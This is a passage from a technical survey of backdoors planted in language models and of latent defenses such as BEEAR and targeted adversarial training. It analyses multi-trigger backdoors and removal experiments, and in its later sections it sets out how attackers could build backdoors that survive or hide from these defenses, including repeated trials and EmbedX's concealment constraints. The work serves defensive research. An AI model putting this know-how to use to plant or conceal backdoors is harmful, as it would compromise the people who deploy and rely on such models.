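A model can contain more than one backdoor, and for latent defenses the number of triggers matters less than what they do. One attacker might choose twenty phrases that all turn off refusal. Another might use one phrase to turn off refusal, a second to insert security holes into code and a third to add a phishing link. Twenty phrases are harder to find in text than one, but only separate targets clearly make it harder to defend the model with a shared perturbation. Each trigger discussed here works alone, whereas the composite attacks that Chen and colleagues call "multi-trigger" need all their pieces at once.

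Let $t_j$ be 1 when trigger $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, and let $h(x)$ again be the hidden state without any trigger. If all $k$ triggers cause the same change $v$, the hidden state is

$$h(x)+\max(t_1,\dots,t_k)\,v.$$

Adding $v$ then reproduces every trigger, however many there are. If each trigger causes its own change, the state is

$$h(x)+t_1v_1+\dots+t_kv_k,$$

and adding $v_1$ reproduces only trigger 1. Triggers with different targets must cause different changes, at least by the time they reach the output. Triggers with the same target might also work through different changes, so only experiments can show whether they share one.

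### Many triggers for one target

In an extreme case, the trigger differs from prompt to prompt. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) trained a generator model to paraphrase prompts so that the wording hides a trigger. Two other models learned to tell the paraphrases from ordinary prompts. The generator scored well when its paraphrase kept the original meaning and the stronger model (Mistral 7B) recognized it but the weaker one (TinyLlama 1.1B) didn't. Without the weaker model, the generator inserted the same string every time.

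The researchers used these paraphrases to poison preference data for DPO, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the poisoned examples. Poisoning about 3% of the data planted the backdoor about as well as using a fixed phrase as the trigger. New triggers were also easy to make. Of 100 paraphrases sampled for each of 512 test prompts, 40% to 60% activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for a model that only changed the style.

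This variety helps against defenses that work on the triggers themselves. Even when the defender had found some of the triggers and retrained the model to behave well on them, the backdoor survived far better than one with a fixed phrase. But when Pathmanathan and colleagues tested Casper and colleagues' untargeted latent adversarial training, it substantially weakened both kinds of backdoor. This is what we would expect if the model recognizes the paraphrases in different ways but does the same thing once it has recognized them. They didn't test BEEAR or the targeted version of latent adversarial training. EmbedX also gives many triggers the same effect, by mapping rare words, misspellings and translations to a single embedding, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* attributes EmbedX's resistance to BEEAR to extra constraints during training.

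A model can also learn several fixed triggers for the same target with little change in how well each one works. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of two to three billion parameters on classification tasks, using "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" as triggers for the attacker's label. In Llama 3.2 3B, "James Bond" had an attack success rate of 89.45% as the only trigger and 88.21% when the model had learned all three. Across the three models and three triggers, no rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. The rates slightly overstate the triggers' effect, since "Tom Jerry", a name not trained as a trigger, produced the target label about 20% of the time.

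Similar triggers reinforced each other. "James" alone worked 42.7% of the time when "James Bond" was the only trigger in the training data, but 70.9% of the time when the data also contained triggers with very similar embeddings. Adding triggers with less similar embeddings made almost no difference (43.0%).

Sivapiromrat and colleagues suggest that triggers coexist because they occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. But their triggers all lead to the same label, so they could coexist just as well by causing the same internal change. We can't tell from success rates which explanation is right.

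In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of backdoors in the same model, all aimed at compliance with harmful requests. They measured the average shift each trigger caused in the hidden state at the last token over 50 prompts, then compared the directions of these shifts. From the middle layers onward, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as the made-up word "BadMagic" and a writing style. The similarity varied more in lower layers, which matters because BEEAR usually perturbs a layer about a third of the way up.

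Two triggers might have similar drifts only because they lead to similar answers. To check this, the researchers used GCG, a jailbreak method that finds a suffix to get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers produced nearly the same answer, the two triggers' drifts resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. The sample is small, but the result supports the idea that the backdoors share something beyond their output. It also illustrates the transfer problem described earlier, since a model can reach the same harmful answer through a different drift.

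### How large a shared perturbation has to be

Now suppose that the model has $k$ backdoors with separate targets, each with its own internal switch. Switch $j$ trips when the hidden state moves by at least 1 along a unit vector $v_j$, and trigger $j$ moves it by exactly that much. A single perturbation that trips every switch has to satisfy

$$\delta\cdot v_j\ge 1\quad\text{for every } j.$$

If the $k$ directions are at right angles to each other, the squared length of $\delta$ is at least the sum of its squared components along them. Each squared component is at least 1, so the smallest perturbation that trips all the switches has norm $\sqrt{k}$. For eight backdoors this is about 2.83, almost three times the drift from any one trigger.

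If the directions overlap, the perturbation can be smaller. When every pair has cosine similarity $\rho\ge 0$, the smallest norm is

$$\|\delta\|=\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

With $\rho=0$ this gives $\sqrt{k}$, and with $\rho=1$ it gives 1, because all the triggers then use the same switch. At $\rho=0.7$, the middle of the range that Iwahana and colleagues found for different types of trigger with the same target, eight backdoors need a norm of only 1.16. A shared perturbation should therefore need only a slightly larger norm for eight triggers with one target than for a single trigger, as long as the triggers' drifts are similar at the layer it perturbs.

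A search with a size limit can find some of the separate switches and miss others. If the directions are at right angles, each switch needs a movement of 1 to trip, and the limit is 2, the perturbation can trip at most four of the eight switches, since $\sqrt{4}=2$. If the search spreads its perturbation evenly over all eight directions, it trips none, because each switch moves by only 0.71.

BEEAR has no explicit size limit, so its search could in principle reach 2.83. But training the model to behave well with all eight switches tripped might not teach it to handle them one at a time. The joint perturbation has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with each trigger's drift. If the model learned only to ignore the joint direction, each trigger would still move its own switch by 7/8 of the original amount, so a trigger that originally pushed its switch 15% past the threshold would still work.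 Actual training might repair the switches more thoroughly, but BEEAR's objective doesn't require this.

Targeted LAT should have less trouble with separate targets because each training example gets its own perturbation. An example whose rejected answer is insecure code needs only the shift that produces insecure code, which has norm 1 regardless of how many other backdoors there are. A defender using BEEAR could get a similar benefit by running a separate search for each suspected behavior. Both methods require the defender to include examples of every behavior. But the pairs in targeted LAT's backdoor tests all contrasted harmful answers with harmless ones.

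### Can repeated rounds find the rest?

BEEAR searches again after each update to the model, so it doesn't have to find everything at once. Suppose a search with a limit of 2 trips four of the eight switches in one round, and training then disables them. Tripping those four no longer produces bad behavior, so optimization in the next round favors the other four. If every repair lasts, two rounds are enough to disable all eight. The same applies when several independent routes lead to one target, because the search can keep making progress while any route remains open.

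Whether this works in practice depends partly on when the defender stops. BEEAR's training ends when the helpfulness score stabilizes, which could happen while some backdoors are still active. As in the two-number example, later rounds could also undo earlier repairs.

The mix of examples also matters, because BEEAR's search minimizes an average over them. If 390 of the 400 examples concern harmful requests and ten concern insecure code, the code examples make up only 2.5% of the objective, so a limited search gains little by devoting any of its perturbation to them.

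If the defender's examples don't cover a backdoor's target, as with the phishing links discussed earlier, more rounds don't help. Once the model handles the behaviors in the examples, the loss is low even if other problems remain, so it can't guide the search toward them. The backdoor can then disappear only if repairing other behaviors happens to remove it too.

In an early comparison of shared and varied targets, Li, He and colleagues (2024, *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*) planted ten triggers at once in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They tested several defenses, including adversarial neuron pruning, which perturbs a network's neurons to find the most sensitive ones and then removes them. Pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 98.2% to 9.7% when all ten triggers had the same target class, but only from 88.3% to 79.1% when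 the targets were random.

The defense also did poorly when each trigger moved an image to the class after its correct one, lowering the rate only from 82.5% to 67.5%. The target there depends on the image, not the trigger, so the result is more relevant to prompt-dependent effects than to separate targets. The study is mainly of historical interest here because it didn't test language models or latent perturbations.

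Separate targets can also be difficult for attackers. *MTAttack* (2025) reports that triggers with different targets interfere with each other in vision-language models, so a trigger can produce the wrong target. Its attack adds training to keep the triggers apart. This suggests that backdoors can overlap unless someone works to separate them, which would help a defender whose repair has to spread from one backdoor to others.

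### Removing one backdoor out of eight

The most detailed study of whether removal spreads comes from June 2026. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors of four classes, each with a different trigger made of three unusual words:

- Language: continuing English text in French or German
- Sentiment: describing something positive or something negative
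- Fixed sentence: printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- Letter case: writing everything in capitals or in lowercase

The researchers used six models with one to eight billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. They planted the backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models with 50 steps of further pre-training, with each trigger in 1% of the examples. The Gaperon models already had language backdoors from their original pre-training, so they added only the other six. A few backdoors, mostly the letter-case ones in smaller models, didn't work well.

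The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. They trained the model for 20 steps on texts, 1% of which contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. To see what happened to the other seven backdoors, they added each trigger to 1,000 new texts and measured how often the target behavior appeared. They also trained a control copy on the same kind of text without triggers. This training had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

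Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects worked in both directions. In Gaperon 8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both, even though it had been planted much later. Removing one backdoor can therefore affect another that has a different target and was planted at a different stage of training.

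The fixed-sentence backdoors were the main exception in all the models. Removing backdoors of other classes left the average success rate of fixed-sentence backdoors close to 100% in Llama 3.1 8B, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

This is compatible with NEEDLE's results. Deleting a single direction per layer worked very well on backdoors with fixed outputs, but NEEDLE measured each backdoor's direction using that backdoor's own trigger. A fixed sentence can have a simple effect that few other backdoors share. If a defender doesn't know the target, training on something else can remove the effect only if it is shared as well as simple.

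### Measuring the distance between two removals

To explain why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues compared how each one changes the model. Take a text that ends with the trigger for backdoor $b$. For every attention head and feed-forward network $\ell$, measure the cosine distance between its output before and after a removal, at the last token. Averaging over many such texts gives one number per component, $\bar d^{\,\ell}$, which shows how much the removal changed it. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) between removing another backdoor $b'$ and removing $b$ itself is

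$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_\ell\Big|\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b'}-\bar d^{\,\ell}_{b}\Big|.$$

The distance is small if the two removals change the same components by similar amounts when trigger $b$ is present.

A smaller distance went with a lower attack success rate, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold. As training to remove one backdoor continued, another backdoor kept working until the distance fell to a certain level, and then its success rate dropped sharply. For the "BOB" backdoor, removing other classes never brought the distance low enough.

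These correlations are less informative than they look because they pool measurements from successive training steps, and in a successful run the distance and the success rate both fall as training proceeds. The distance also partly measures whether removal succeeded, because it compares each run with one that did remove the backdoor. Any training that suppresses the French backdoor has to change how the model processes the French trigger, and will probably bring the model closer to the reference. The distance is therefore better evidence of which removals spread than of why they spread.

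CASD also measures how much each component changes but not in which direction. Two removals could have a distance of zero even if they change the same attention heads in opposite directions. A small distance therefore doesn't show that one shared perturbation would reproduce both backdoors.

### What this means for defenders without a trigger

The defender in these experiments knew one of the real triggers, while BEEAR and targeted LAT start without any. All eight triggers consist of three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text, so the repair may have spread because the model learned to ignore strings of that kind. Training against a perturbation at layer 9 could not teach this, because the input contains no trigger for the layers below to learn to ignore. With latent defenses, the repair would spread only through effects that the triggers share.

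As a check, Bouger and colleagues replaced the three words that triggered positive sentiment with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, which suggests that the similar form of the original triggers isn't the whole explanation. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The researchers attribute the limited spread to their choice of this pair, and they didn't test other forms of trigger systematically.

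Removal also spread further when the learning rate was higher and when a larger share of the examples contained the known trigger. A defender who wants a repair to reach unknown backdoors might therefore need to train harder than removing the known one requires. With a latent defense, that would mean continuing to train after the search has stopped finding bad behavior, and there is no evidence yet on whether this would help.

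### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Shared mechanisms would help explain why, in Huang and colleagues' agents, planting and then removing a known backdoor often removed an unknown one too. Iwahana and colleagues tested the same strategy on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model already had an unknown backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The defender trained each model to answer 200 harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", and then to refuse 200 requests containing the same word. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

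Across the three models and three types of trigger, the unknown backdoor's attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7.1%. The rates were still at least 61% after planting "BadMagic" and before the removal step, so planting alone didn't cause the drop. The table compares the method with BEEAR and with plain fine-tuning on refusals for Llama 3.1 8B, with MT-Bench helpfulness scores in brackets.

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Planting and removal |
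|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% (5.30) | 57.6% (5.40) | 8.1% (1.59) | 1.0% (5.44) |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% (5.21) | 87.9% (5.44) | 58.6% (4.74) | 7.1% (5.42) |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% (5.04) | 24.2% (5.32) | 16.2% (4.56) | 2.0% (5.19) |

Fine-tuning on refusals did much worse, so planting the extra backdoor clearly helps. BEEAR did badly here even though each model had only one backdoor, with a target that "Sure" should cover. It left the style backdoor at 58.6%, and it removed most of the string backdoor but damaged the model's general ability in the process. The researchers perturbed layer 10, within the range that had worked best in the original tests, but they report a single run and generally didn't tune the compared methods' settings.

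The method also handled several triggers with one target. Three models each had three unknown backdoors of different types, all aimed at harmful requests, and the defender planted "BadMagic" during the same training that planted them. Removing "BadMagic" left none of the unknown backdoors above 4.1% in any model. The method also worked when the target was wrong answers to school mathematics problems, which have no common output, although the planted backdoor again had the same target as the unknown one. Llama's accuracy with the unknown trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% without a trigger.

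The method mostly failed when the planted and unknown backdoors had different targets. Iwahana and colleagues planted and then removed a backdoor that made the model begin answers with "You are stupid", while the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests. The unknown backdoor's rate fell from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, but rose slightly in Mistral, from 82.8% to 83.8%. The planted backdoor disappeared almost completely, as in the retriever experiments described earlier.

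*Backdoor Collapse* describes a similar defense that had more success when the planted and unknown triggers produced different outputs. In one example, an unknown trigger made the model begin its answers with "Aha". The defender planted two triggers that made the model reply "What can I say", and added a training loss that pulled their final-layer hidden states together. The unknown trigger's hidden states moved toward the same cluster, and it began to produce "What can I say" instead of "Aha". Training the model to answer normally on prompts with the planted triggers then removed the unknown backdoor as well.

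For backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the low attack success rates mentioned earlier averaged 4.41% across the three models and never exceeded 9.2%. The defense also removed a backdoor that made the model refuse and then give a harmful answer, although that test used only 26 examples. Other measurements also suggest that the old trigger had switched to the new mechanism. Before the new triggers were planted, disabling one attention head in the most important layers lowered the old trigger's success rate by about 40% on average. Afterwards, disabling one head in the layers that the planted triggers used lowered it by about 94%.

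The two studies are hard to compare because they differ in several ways. "Aha" and "What can I say" are both short, harmless phrases, so they may have more in common than an insult and compliance with a harmful request. *Backdoor Collapse* also planted two triggers and deliberately pulled their representations together. Planting them replaced the unknown backdoor's behavior, whereas in most of Iwahana and colleagues' tests the unknown backdoor kept its own behavior until the removal step.

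Planting a new backdoor doesn't always overwrite the old one, either. When Li and colleagues planted triggers in an image classifier one after another, the success rate of a one-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after one more trigger and to 2.5% after two. But a later trigger also raised an earlier one's success rate from 45% back to 100%.

### Testing latent defenses directly

None of these experiments applied BEEAR or targeted LAT to a model with several backdoors that had different targets. Iwahana and colleagues' comparison with BEEAR comes closest, but each model had only one backdoor. The failure with different targets suggests that a latent defense trained only on harmful requests could also leave other backdoors in place. The analogy isn't exact, however, because latent defenses don't rely on a planted backdoor.

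BEEAR failed on the Shakespearean style even when that was the only trigger, so a direct test would have to separate the effect of having several backdoors from the difficulty of removing each one. Researchers could plant backdoors for harmful answers, insecure code and phishing links, first in separate models and then together in one. They could run each defense with examples of all three behaviors and again with examples of only one. If a defense removes a backdoor when it is alone but not when it is planted with the others, even with examples of all three behaviors, the search or the repair can't handle several targets at once. If the backdoor survives only when the defense has no examples of its behavior, a longer list of suspected behaviors would help.

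## Backdoors trained to survive the defense

Most of the attackers discussed so far were not trying to defeat BEEAR or targeted LAT. Some of their backdoors survived BEEAR anyway, including the clean-label ones and the one triggered by Shakespearean style. An adaptive attacker, who designs the backdoor knowing which defense others will use, should do at least as well, since they can reuse a design that already works. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained their paraphrase generator against a model that looked for triggers in text, not against a latent-perturbation defense, and untargeted LAT still weakened the backdoor.

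### A third level of optimization

BEEAR already has two levels of optimization, the search for a perturbation and the training against it. An adaptive attacker adds a third level around these two, by choosing the starting weights so that the backdoor still works after the defense has finished. Let $\theta$ be the weights the attacker releases and $D(\theta)$ the weights after the defense. The attacker's problem is

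$$\max_{\theta}\ \Pr_x\big[F_{D(\theta)}(\tau(x))\text{ shows the target behavior}\big],$$

with the condition that the released model behaves normally on prompts without the trigger. The defense itself is

$$D(\theta)=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{outer}}\big(\theta',\delta^{*}(\theta')\big)\ \text{ starting from }\theta,\qquad \delta^{*}(\theta')=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}(\theta',\delta),$$

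where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{outer}}$ are the losses of BEEAR's two steps. For targeted LAT, a separate perturbation for each prompt, with norm at most $\epsilon$, replaces $\delta^{*}$.

The attacker can influence $D(\theta)$ only because the weights that training ends at depend on the starting weights $\theta$. Many different weights give the defender an equally low loss, including some that still contain the backdoor, and training tends to stop near where it started. Min and colleagues saw something like this in image classifiers, where most repairs left the weights close to those of the backdoored model.

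Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR's two-level structure makes it hard to attack by intuition. A principled attack might have to optimize all three levels together, and they point out that researchers have done little work on doing this efficiently for large language models. To see the difficulty, suppose the defense takes $Q$ training steps of the form $\theta_{q+1}=\theta_q-\eta\,g(\theta_q)$, starting from $\theta_0=\theta$. An attacker who wants to improve $\theta$ by gradient descent has to know how a small change in $\theta$ affects the final weights. By the chain rule, this is

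$$\frac{\partial D(\theta)}{\partial\theta}=\big(I-\eta\nabla g(\theta_{Q-1})\big)\cdots\big(I-\eta\nabla g(\theta_0)\big).$$

For a model with seven billion parameters, each factor is a matrix with seven billion rows and columns. An exact calculation can avoid writing these matrices out, but it still has to follow every step of the defense, and each $g(\theta_q)$ depends on an inner search that also takes many steps.

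This makes the best possible attack expensive to find, but an attacker doesn't need the best one. They could plant backdoors in several ways, run the defense on each model and release one that survives. BEEAR's speed makes this easier. It took 0.1 hours in Zeng and colleagues' comparison with the token search, so the same hardware could run it about 240 times a day, not counting the time to plant the backdoors. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of surviving, the chance of at least one survivor in 100 attempts would be

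$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%.$$

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and the attacker doesn't know the defender's exact settings. A defender could perturb a different layer from the one the attacker tested, or use other examples of bad behavior. But BEEAR works well only in a fairly narrow range of layers, so the defender can't vary the layer much.

Zeng and colleagues also suggest that a successful attack might produce "more disjoint trajectories in the embedding space", meaning that the trigger would move different prompts in different directions. They doubt that a model with such a backdoor would reliably misbehave with the trigger and behave well without it. The earlier two-number example has separate directions and works on every prompt, so nothing rules out such a backdoor in principle, but it is much less certain that an attacker could train one into a real language model.

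### EmbedX and its test against BEEAR

*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The attacker releases a model and controls all of its training. Most backdoors use a word or phrase as the trigger, but EmbedX first optimizes a vector in the embedding layer, where the model converts tokens into numbers. The attacker then adjusts the embeddings of ordinary words to resemble that vector, so that each word activates the backdoor. Adding another trigger word takes less than a second because the rest of the model stays the same. The attack success rate was close to 100% on four models with seven to nine billion parameters.

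Yan, Li and colleagues noticed that backdoors leave statistical traces inside the model, so they added two constraints to hide them. The constraints make prompts with the trigger resemble prompts without it in two respects:

- how the energy of the hidden states is spread over different frequencies, when a wavelet transform treats the numbers in them as a signal
- the size of the gradients, which show how strongly the training loss responds to changes in the model's trained weights

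These two statistics summarize what happens inside the model, and quite different hidden states can have the same summary. For example, reversing the sign of every number in a vector leaves its energy distribution unchanged. By the cut argument, the hidden states can't be identical with and without the trigger, so a working backdoor that meets the constraints must rely on some difference that the two statistics don't measure.

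The test against BEEAR used Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The backdoor was meant to make the model tell the user to click on a malicious link. Before the defense, it worked on every test prompt, with or without the constraints. After BEEAR, it worked on 44.5% of prompts without the constraints and 82.0% with them. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.1 points.

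BEEAR did poorly even without the constraints, considering that it left no more than 9.2% in its original tests. The choice of target, a malicious link, could explain this, since Zeng and colleagues had warned that BEEAR might miss that kind of behavior. In their account of the test, Yan, Li and colleagues don't say which examples of bad behavior they gave BEEAR, which layer they perturbed or which of the four models they used.

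Both versions had the same target, so a poor choice of examples can't by itself explain the gap of 37.5 percentage points. Chance variation between prompts is also unlikely to explain it, because the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about nine points even if each rate came from only 200 prompts. The result is therefore good evidence that the constraints helped the backdoor survive.

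It is weaker evidence that the constraints helped the backdoor evade BEEAR's search. If BEEAR was searching for the wrong behavior, the success rate may have fallen to 44.5% only as a side effect of further training, and the constraints may have helped the backdoor resist further training of any kind. Another of Yan, Li and colleagues' experiments gives some support for this. After fine-tuning on 3,000 additional examples, EmbedX still worked 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the composite attack CBA and 64% for a simple word trigger. The researchers partly credit the constraints, although they didn't fine-tune a version without them. The comparison is also rough because the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs had fallen below 50% by then.

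Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning both versions of EmbedX on BEEAR's safe examples without any perturbation. If the gap remained about as large, the constraints would mainly be protecting the backdoor from ordinary training. If the gap disappeared, the constraints would be interfering with the perturbation search.

The number of trigger words shouldn't matter for BEEAR, since the words all have the same effect. It did matter for TextGuard, a defense that trains several classifiers on different parts of each sentence and takes a vote. TextGuard reduced the backdoor's success rate to 62% with one trigger word but left it at 100% with three.

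The BEEAR test covers only one dataset, and it turns both constraints on or off together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. More importantly, the attacker did not include BEEAR in the training. EmbedX is a general attempt to hide a backdoor, and it doesn't solve the three-level problem. The 82% rate might be higher if the attacker optimized against BEEAR directly, or considerably lower if the defender included malicious links among the examples.

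### What hiding costs the attacker

An attacker who tries to make the drift smaller faces a trade-off. Suppose the harmful reply becomes likely once its log-odds rise by $m$, and let $K$ be the most that the log-odds can change for each unit of movement in the hidden state. The drift $D(x)$ then has to satisfy

$$m\le K\,\|D(x)\|.$$

If $m$ is 5, $K$ must be at least 0.5 when the drift has norm 10, and at least 5 when the attacker shrinks the drift to norm 1. The later layers then have to respond more strongly to small changes, which could make the backdoor easier for a gradient search to find. A shorter drift is also more likely to fit within targeted LAT's limit. Hiding a backdoor from a detector that looks for unusual hidden states might therefore make it more vulnerable to targeted LAT, but nobody has tested this on EmbedX.

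The clearest measurement of a drawback comes from a different kind of model, the masked diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over several steps, often many words at a time. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that the developers of two backdoor attacks on these models found BEEAR ineffective, even though neither attack was built around it. Their defense, UNMASK, hides each token of the prompt in turn and measures how much this changes the model's first predictions for the answer. It gives a high score to a token that strongly affects these predictions but fits poorly with the rest of the prompt. UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered inputs on average while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

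Wang and colleagues then tested the detector against an attacker who knew how it works. While planting a backdoor that inserts malicious code, this attacker penalized any difference the trigger made to the model's first predictions. The penalty suppressed the signal the detector relies on, but it also lowered the attack success rate from 0.82 to 0.06 at the smallest penalty weight with a reported success rate, and to 0.02 at the largest.

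This is close to what one would expect, because the penalty and the backdoor have opposite aims. Let $\kappa$ be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's complete answers with and without the trigger. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that

$$\text{ASR}-\text{(rate of the target behavior without the trigger)}\ \le\ \sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

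If a penalty reduced $\kappa$ to 0.01, the trigger could raise the rate of bad behavior by at most seven percentage points. An effective backdoor must be visible in the complete answers, because its purpose is to change them.

UNMASK, however, examines only the first predictions and considers each position in the answer separately. In a proof about their method, Wang and colleagues give an example of what this can miss. The answer has two tokens, and the first is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second nearly always differs from the first without the trigger and nearly always matches it with the trigger. In both cases, each token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so comparing one position at a time doesn't reveal the trigger's effect.

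A backdoor could therefore pass this penalty in principle, but ordinary training didn't find a way to do so when Wang and colleagues tried it with one model, one trigger and one target. At a penalty weight of 0.3, the trigger's median influence on the first predictions had fallen from 4.44 to 0.11, but the smallest nonzero weight for which they report an attack success rate is 0.5. An attacker would look for a compromise at lower weights, which might have left a backdoor that was harder to detect and still worked fairly often.

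Hiding from BEEAR could weaken a backdoor much less than this. The penalty in the diffusion experiment acted on the model's output, where the trigger has to make a difference. EmbedX's constraints acted on summaries of the model's internal processing, where the difference can take many forms, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. To survive BEEAR, a backdoor only needs the perturbation that BEEAR finds to be a poor substitute for the trigger. Its triggered hidden states don't have to look normal. Detectors that read hidden states also do worse, and sometimes fail, on models trained to hide from them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't read hidden states and caught one such model.

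### Training a backdoor more or less intensively

Some backdoors become harder to find without any special constraint. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, changed only how intensively they trained a backdoor. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to recognize hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure.

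Researchers compared a standard amount of training with two alternatives. Gentler training used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough. Harsher training used a higher learning rate and continued for much longer. Each alternative made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered every combination of three detectors, two tasks and three triggers. In one case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%.

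Two of the three detectors, like BEEAR, use gradients to search the embedding space. They search for a trigger that makes the model give the wrong label. The third detector uses statistics of the model's weights, which harsher training moved far outside the range it had learned from. For the gradient searches, the problem after gentler training is that even the real trigger has a high loss, about 5.0 compared with 0.6 after standard training in the case that Yan, Mo and colleagues examined. The search might reach the trigger, but the detector wouldn't identify it as one. After harsher training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, and the loss is nearly flat around it, so the gradient provides little guidance.

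Gentler training should be less effective against BEEAR, which trains against whatever perturbation it finds without first testing whether it has found a backdoor. A weak backdoor could still survive if the search finds a stronger, unrelated perturbation that produces the bad behavior.

Flat regions are a more serious concern. Suppose that the backdoor adds

$$b\,\max(0,\ w\cdot\delta-c)$$

to the log-odds of the harmful reply when the perturbation is $\delta$, where $w$ is the direction that activates it and $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. Until the perturbation has moved by $c$ along $w$, this term is zero, and so is its gradient. BEEAR starts from zero, so at first the backdoor does nothing to draw the search toward $w$. The search might still get there if other ways of producing "Sure" happen to point in a similar direction. For backdoors that switch off refusal, this seems fairly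 likely, since their directions overlap with the ones the model already uses for refusal. It seems less likely for something like a malicious link.

In this example, restarting the search from zero, as BEEAR does in every round, wouldn't solve the problem. Starting from several random perturbations might, because some of them could already be past the threshold. Random starts would be less useful in a real model, where hidden states have thousands of dimensions and most random directions are nearly orthogonal to $w$.

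The RoBERTa experiments tested detection in a small classifier, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to removing backdoors from larger models. But they make trial and error look more promising for an attacker, since learning rates and training times are easy to vary. In the sleeper-agent replications, the choice of optimizer also affected whether a backdoor survived fine-tuning. A defense can therefore look more reliable than it is if it is tested on backdoors that were each planted in only one standard way.

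### Adaptive tests of later removal methods

Several removal methods have appeared since BEEAR, but they make different assumptions, so a backdoor designed to survive one may not survive another. The method closest to BEEAR's setting is from Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim's 2026 paper, *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. According to the paper, the method doesn't require the trigger. It creates synthetic backdoored versions of a model, combines the changes in their weights to identify suspicious components, and then fine-tunes the model.

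This method relies on the attacker's backdoor using some of the same components as the defender's synthetic ones. To defeat it, an attacker would presumably need a backdoor whose weight changes are unlike those of common backdoors. Varying the drift from prompt to prompt might not be enough, because the same attention heads could produce all of those drifts. Conversely, a backdoor could use unfamiliar components and still cause a simple shift that BEEAR would find. Running both kinds of defense might therefore be harder to evade than running either alone, though each could also damage the model's useful abilities.

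*Plato's Form* (2026) takes a similar approach but requires a collection of clean and backdoored model pairs. It uses these to build a prototype of how backdoors change a model's weights, then finds the layers of the suspect model that match the prototype and suppresses the matching components. In tests on two instruction-tuned models, which included adaptive backdoors, the method balanced backdoor removal and usefulness better than six earlier defenses. This result is encouraging for the method but provides little evidence about BEEAR or targeted LAT, because adapting a backdoor to a prototype of weight changes is a different problem from adapting it to a search over hidden states.

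*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) describes a third method. It first searches the poisoned training data for suspicious examples that form small, tight clusters, and estimates the trigger from them. It then trains the model to give the same predictions, and have similar hidden states, whether or not an input contains the estimated trigger. Someone who has downloaded only the model's weights couldn't do the first step.

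Their paper also describes a problem with using the attack success rate to measure whether a backdoor has been removed. Some unlearning methods increase the model's loss on the attacker's target label. If a trigger makes a classifier label every news article "Sports", these methods make "Sports" less likely and all the other labels more likely. An article about world politics might then be labeled "Business" instead of "Sports" when the trigger is present. The original attack success rate would be zero, but the trigger would still control the answer. BEEAR and targeted LAT should be less prone to this because they train toward a particular safe answer. A careful test would still compare all answers with and without the trigger, not just count how often the model gives the attacker's original target.

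Chapagain and colleagues tested their method on five models, three classification datasets and three kinds of trigger, and it did better than the strongest competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations on their main measures. It worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure. On news articles, Mistral 7B labeled only 46.8% of triggered inputs correctly after the repair, compared with 78.5% for a model trained without the poisoned data. They didn't compare their method with BEEAR, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

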